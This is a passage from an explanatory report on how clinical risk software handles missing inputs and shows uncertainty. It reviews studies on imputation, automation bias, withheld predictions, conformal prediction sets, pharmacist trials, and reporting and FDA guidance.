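Haitjema and colleagues conclude that clinicians need more accurate imputations before they will be comfortable using them in routine care. Their third case is evidence against this. Nearly all the clinicians found its imputed risk close enough to the true one, yet they had been least comfortable with this case beforehand. The team acknowledges that comfort did not necessarily reflect how well the imputation performed. Clinicians disliked seeing diabetes expressed as a probability, and more accurate probabilities would not change that. They also all saw the cases in the same order, so they rated case 3 just after seeing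 the software make a large error in case 2.

More accurate methods may not exist, either. Under the joint normal model, the known inputs would have to explain 75% of a missing input's variation to halve the width of its interval. In Debray's data on chest infections, temperature explained about 6% of the variation in C-reactive protein. A method that reported narrow intervals from such a weak relationship would be overconfident. Berkelmans and colleagues found that complex imputation methods predicted cardiovascular disease no better than imputing the population median. Modelers can fix the negative numbers more easily, by taking logarithms before imputation.

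The clinicians' reluctance may also have been right. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* notes that for statins, with a threshold of 10%, an interval from 30 to 95% may be acceptable, while a narrower one from 5 to 30%, which includes the threshold, may not be. The Utrecht cases all had risks near their threshold, so even a modest uncertainty interval would have crossed it. In case 2, 93% of the clinicians wanted to measure cholesterol before treating, which is sensible for such a patient.

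If nobody can get the measurement in time, though, the doctor still has to decide, and ignoring the imputed risk means relying on a guess. This might do little harm, since the clinicians' own guesses at the missing values were generally quite close. The study does not settle this because it measured comfort rather than decisions, and the two can differ. In *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, a randomized trial of a risk calculator for blood clots, the vast majority of clinicians said the calculator had contributed to their treatment decisions, whether or not they had changed those decisions.

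The study also did not test the method this report describes. The dashboard calculated one risk from the most likely values, so the clinicians never saw how much the risk itself might vary.

### How a doctor could misread the screen

A doctor may mistake an imputed value for a measurement. For the patient with the missing blood test, the most likely result is negative. If the software puts "negative" in the results field, her doctor may rule out the condition, although one in five patients like her would test positive. A colleague who later sees a result on file may not order the test. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

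The Utrecht screen marked imputed values with an interval, which a doctor could easily mistake for the uncertainty in the risk. Take an invented patient whose risk is 15% at the most likely values. His screen shows a systolic blood pressure of 138 (102 to 174) and a C-reactive protein of 2 (0.3 to 12). The second interval looks far worse because its ends differ 40-fold. But suppose that ten points of blood pressure add 0.1 to the score and a doubling of C-reactive protein adds 0.07. Then his risk ranges from 11 to 20% across the blood pressure interval, and only from 13 to 17% across the C-reactive protein interval, so the doctor should measure his blood pressure. A more useful line would read "Blood pressure not measured. Risk about 15%, probably 11 to 20% once measured."

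Even an interval for the risk can mislead a doctor who reads it as an error bar on the average. Suppose another patient has an averaged prediction of 8%, and a missing test has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 35% and a nine-in-ten chance of lowering it to 5%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, a doctor might see "8%, possibly 35%" and treat to be safe. Treating 1,000 such patients would help 80 and be needless for 920. At this threshold, the harm exceeds the benefit by the equivalent of 200 needless treatments. The possible 35% is a reason to order the test, which is worth 0.25 units on the scale used earlier, but not a reason to treat without it.

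A narrow spread does not prove that a prediction is reliable, because it leaves out uncertainty about the model's coefficients. That uncertainty was large in the 500-patient heart attack model from Riley and colleagues. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested a related problem by showing medical experts blood cell images with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. Some of the classifications were wrong but had low uncertainty. The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates alone cannot counter overconfidence in a model's predictions, though the test was very small, with five experts answering nine questions each.

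### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

The experiment that came closest to testing a display of sampled predictions had pharmacists check pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 US pharmacists to one of two kinds of AI advice. One group saw checkboxes for whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other also saw a histogram of 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with the advice and 100 without it. The team lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that every pharmacist would see enough errors.

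| AI advice | Decisions per group | Correct with checkboxes only | Correct with histogram too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves the drug | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects the drug | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly rejects a correct drug | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly approves an incorrect drug | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Without AI, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of the correct drugs and caught 81.2% of the incorrect ones. Lester and colleagues emphasize that the histogram protected people against wrong approvals, but the last row shows a difference of only two bottles out of 30. The result is stronger across all rows, where the histogram group let through 18 of 360 incorrect drugs, against 34 for the checkbox group. The histogram group also rejected 86 of 1,140 correct drugs, against 52, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% against 94.2%).

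Showing uncertainty therefore made the pharmacists more careful about approving drugs, but not necessarily more accurate. The extra care is worthwhile in a pharmacy, where rejecting a correct drug means a second check and dispensing the wrong one can injure someone. Some of the difference may come from the participants, since each group had 15 people and the checkbox group was about seven years older on average.

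Showing uncertainty can also raise trust in general. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. The physicians also rated the outlines as better (3.7 versus 3.4), although uncertainty information does not improve an outline. Faster review and higher trust are beneficial only if physicians still catch the bad outlines.

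Inexperienced doctors may be more likely to follow wrong AI risk estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The odds that advanced residents followed a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents. For example, if early-stage residents had followed wrong estimates half the time, advanced residents would have done so about 8% of the time.

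### When the software withholds its answer

Developers may think returning no score is the safe choice because they assume doctors will then decide as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases had no AI. In the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

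| Decisions where the AI was unreliable | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read the message as a sign that the disease is absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. Another possible explanation is that the remaining predictions drew attention to the other diseases. Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was two points higher, but the study was too small to test this difference formally.

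The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the change from the first column. The comparison between the other two columns is randomized and therefore more reliable. The team also identified wrong predictions by looking up the true diagnosis, which real software cannot do. Software that withholds a risk because cholesterol is missing can display that reason, which has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill. Doing so might prevent the misunderstanding, but the experiment did not test it.

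Clinicians often want the software to abstain when it is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about AI prescribing in two scenarios. When more knowledge could reduce the uncertainty, as with a missing test result, 47% preferred that the AI abstain and 37% preferred a summary of the competing options. When more knowledge could not reduce it, 15% preferred abstention and 71% preferred the summary. These are stated preferences, and the trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that abstention could lead to more missed treatments.

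### Lists of possible diagnoses

Software can also show a conformal set of possible answers instead of a single answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The trial did not involve clinicians or medical decisions.

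Doctors could find the sets harder to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with several experts' labels for the same cell images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A doctor who treats every class in a set as a serious possibility might order needless tests. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

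The evidence is weakest on test ordering, where information about missing inputs should help most. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence on referrals and testing as very low. In one experiment it describes, on strep throat, clinicians who agreed more with the AI reported less trust in it and ordered more tests. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could not show whether the extra tests protect patients when the AI is wrong. A direct trial would give clinicians the same incomplete records with and without the same-decision probability, and count how often they ordered the tests that would have changed the treatment.

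### Passing the uncertainty on to patients

Riley and colleagues want every risk model to report its uncertainty, but do not think doctors should always share it with patients. Some people already find a single risk hard to understand, and a range around it adds uncertainty about the risk itself. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids warns that this uncertainty can be distressing.

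The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted the information. One representative recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" for a patient with a rare bone cancer, and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. Knowing the range around it might have changed the treatment. The same person accepted that some families would rather not know, especially if only one treatment is available.

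A missing test is probably easier to explain than uncertainty about a model's coefficients, because the patient can have the test done.

### What developers have to disclose

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a checklist of 27 main items for articles on prediction models. Developers should report the amount of missing data, how they handled it, and how it may have affected the results. Two other items cover use in the clinic. Developers should describe how users should assess and handle poor or unavailable inputs, whether users have to take part in handling the inputs, and what expertise they need. An article that reports only "we used multiple imputation" explains how developers handled missing data, but not what a clinic should do when a patient has no cholesterol result.

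These items only require reporting, so a developer can satisfy them by writing "enter the population mean." The checklist also requires confidence intervals for a model's performance, but not for an individual patient's risk.

PROBAST+AI, a companion tool, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are sound. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, it covers participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Reviewers check whether the inputs will be available when clinicians intend to use the model, and how the developers handled missing data. Even a highly accurate model should do badly on availability if it needs a laboratory result that most clinics don't receive until the next day.

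A 2016 US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so it is not regulated as one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29. According to the National Law Review, one criterion for exclusion is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The software should therefore describe its inputs and their quality, explain its methods and limitations in plain language, and give context specific to the patient. CITI Program, a training provider, lists missing or odd inputs as part of that context. It adds that software that directly advises patients or caregivers will generally count as a device.

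A developer who silently enters a patient with no recorded smoking status as a non-smoker would thus have a weaker case for the exemption than one who flags the missing value. But a label reading "smoking status missing" would seem to be enough, even if the patient's actual status could move their risk across the treatment threshold.
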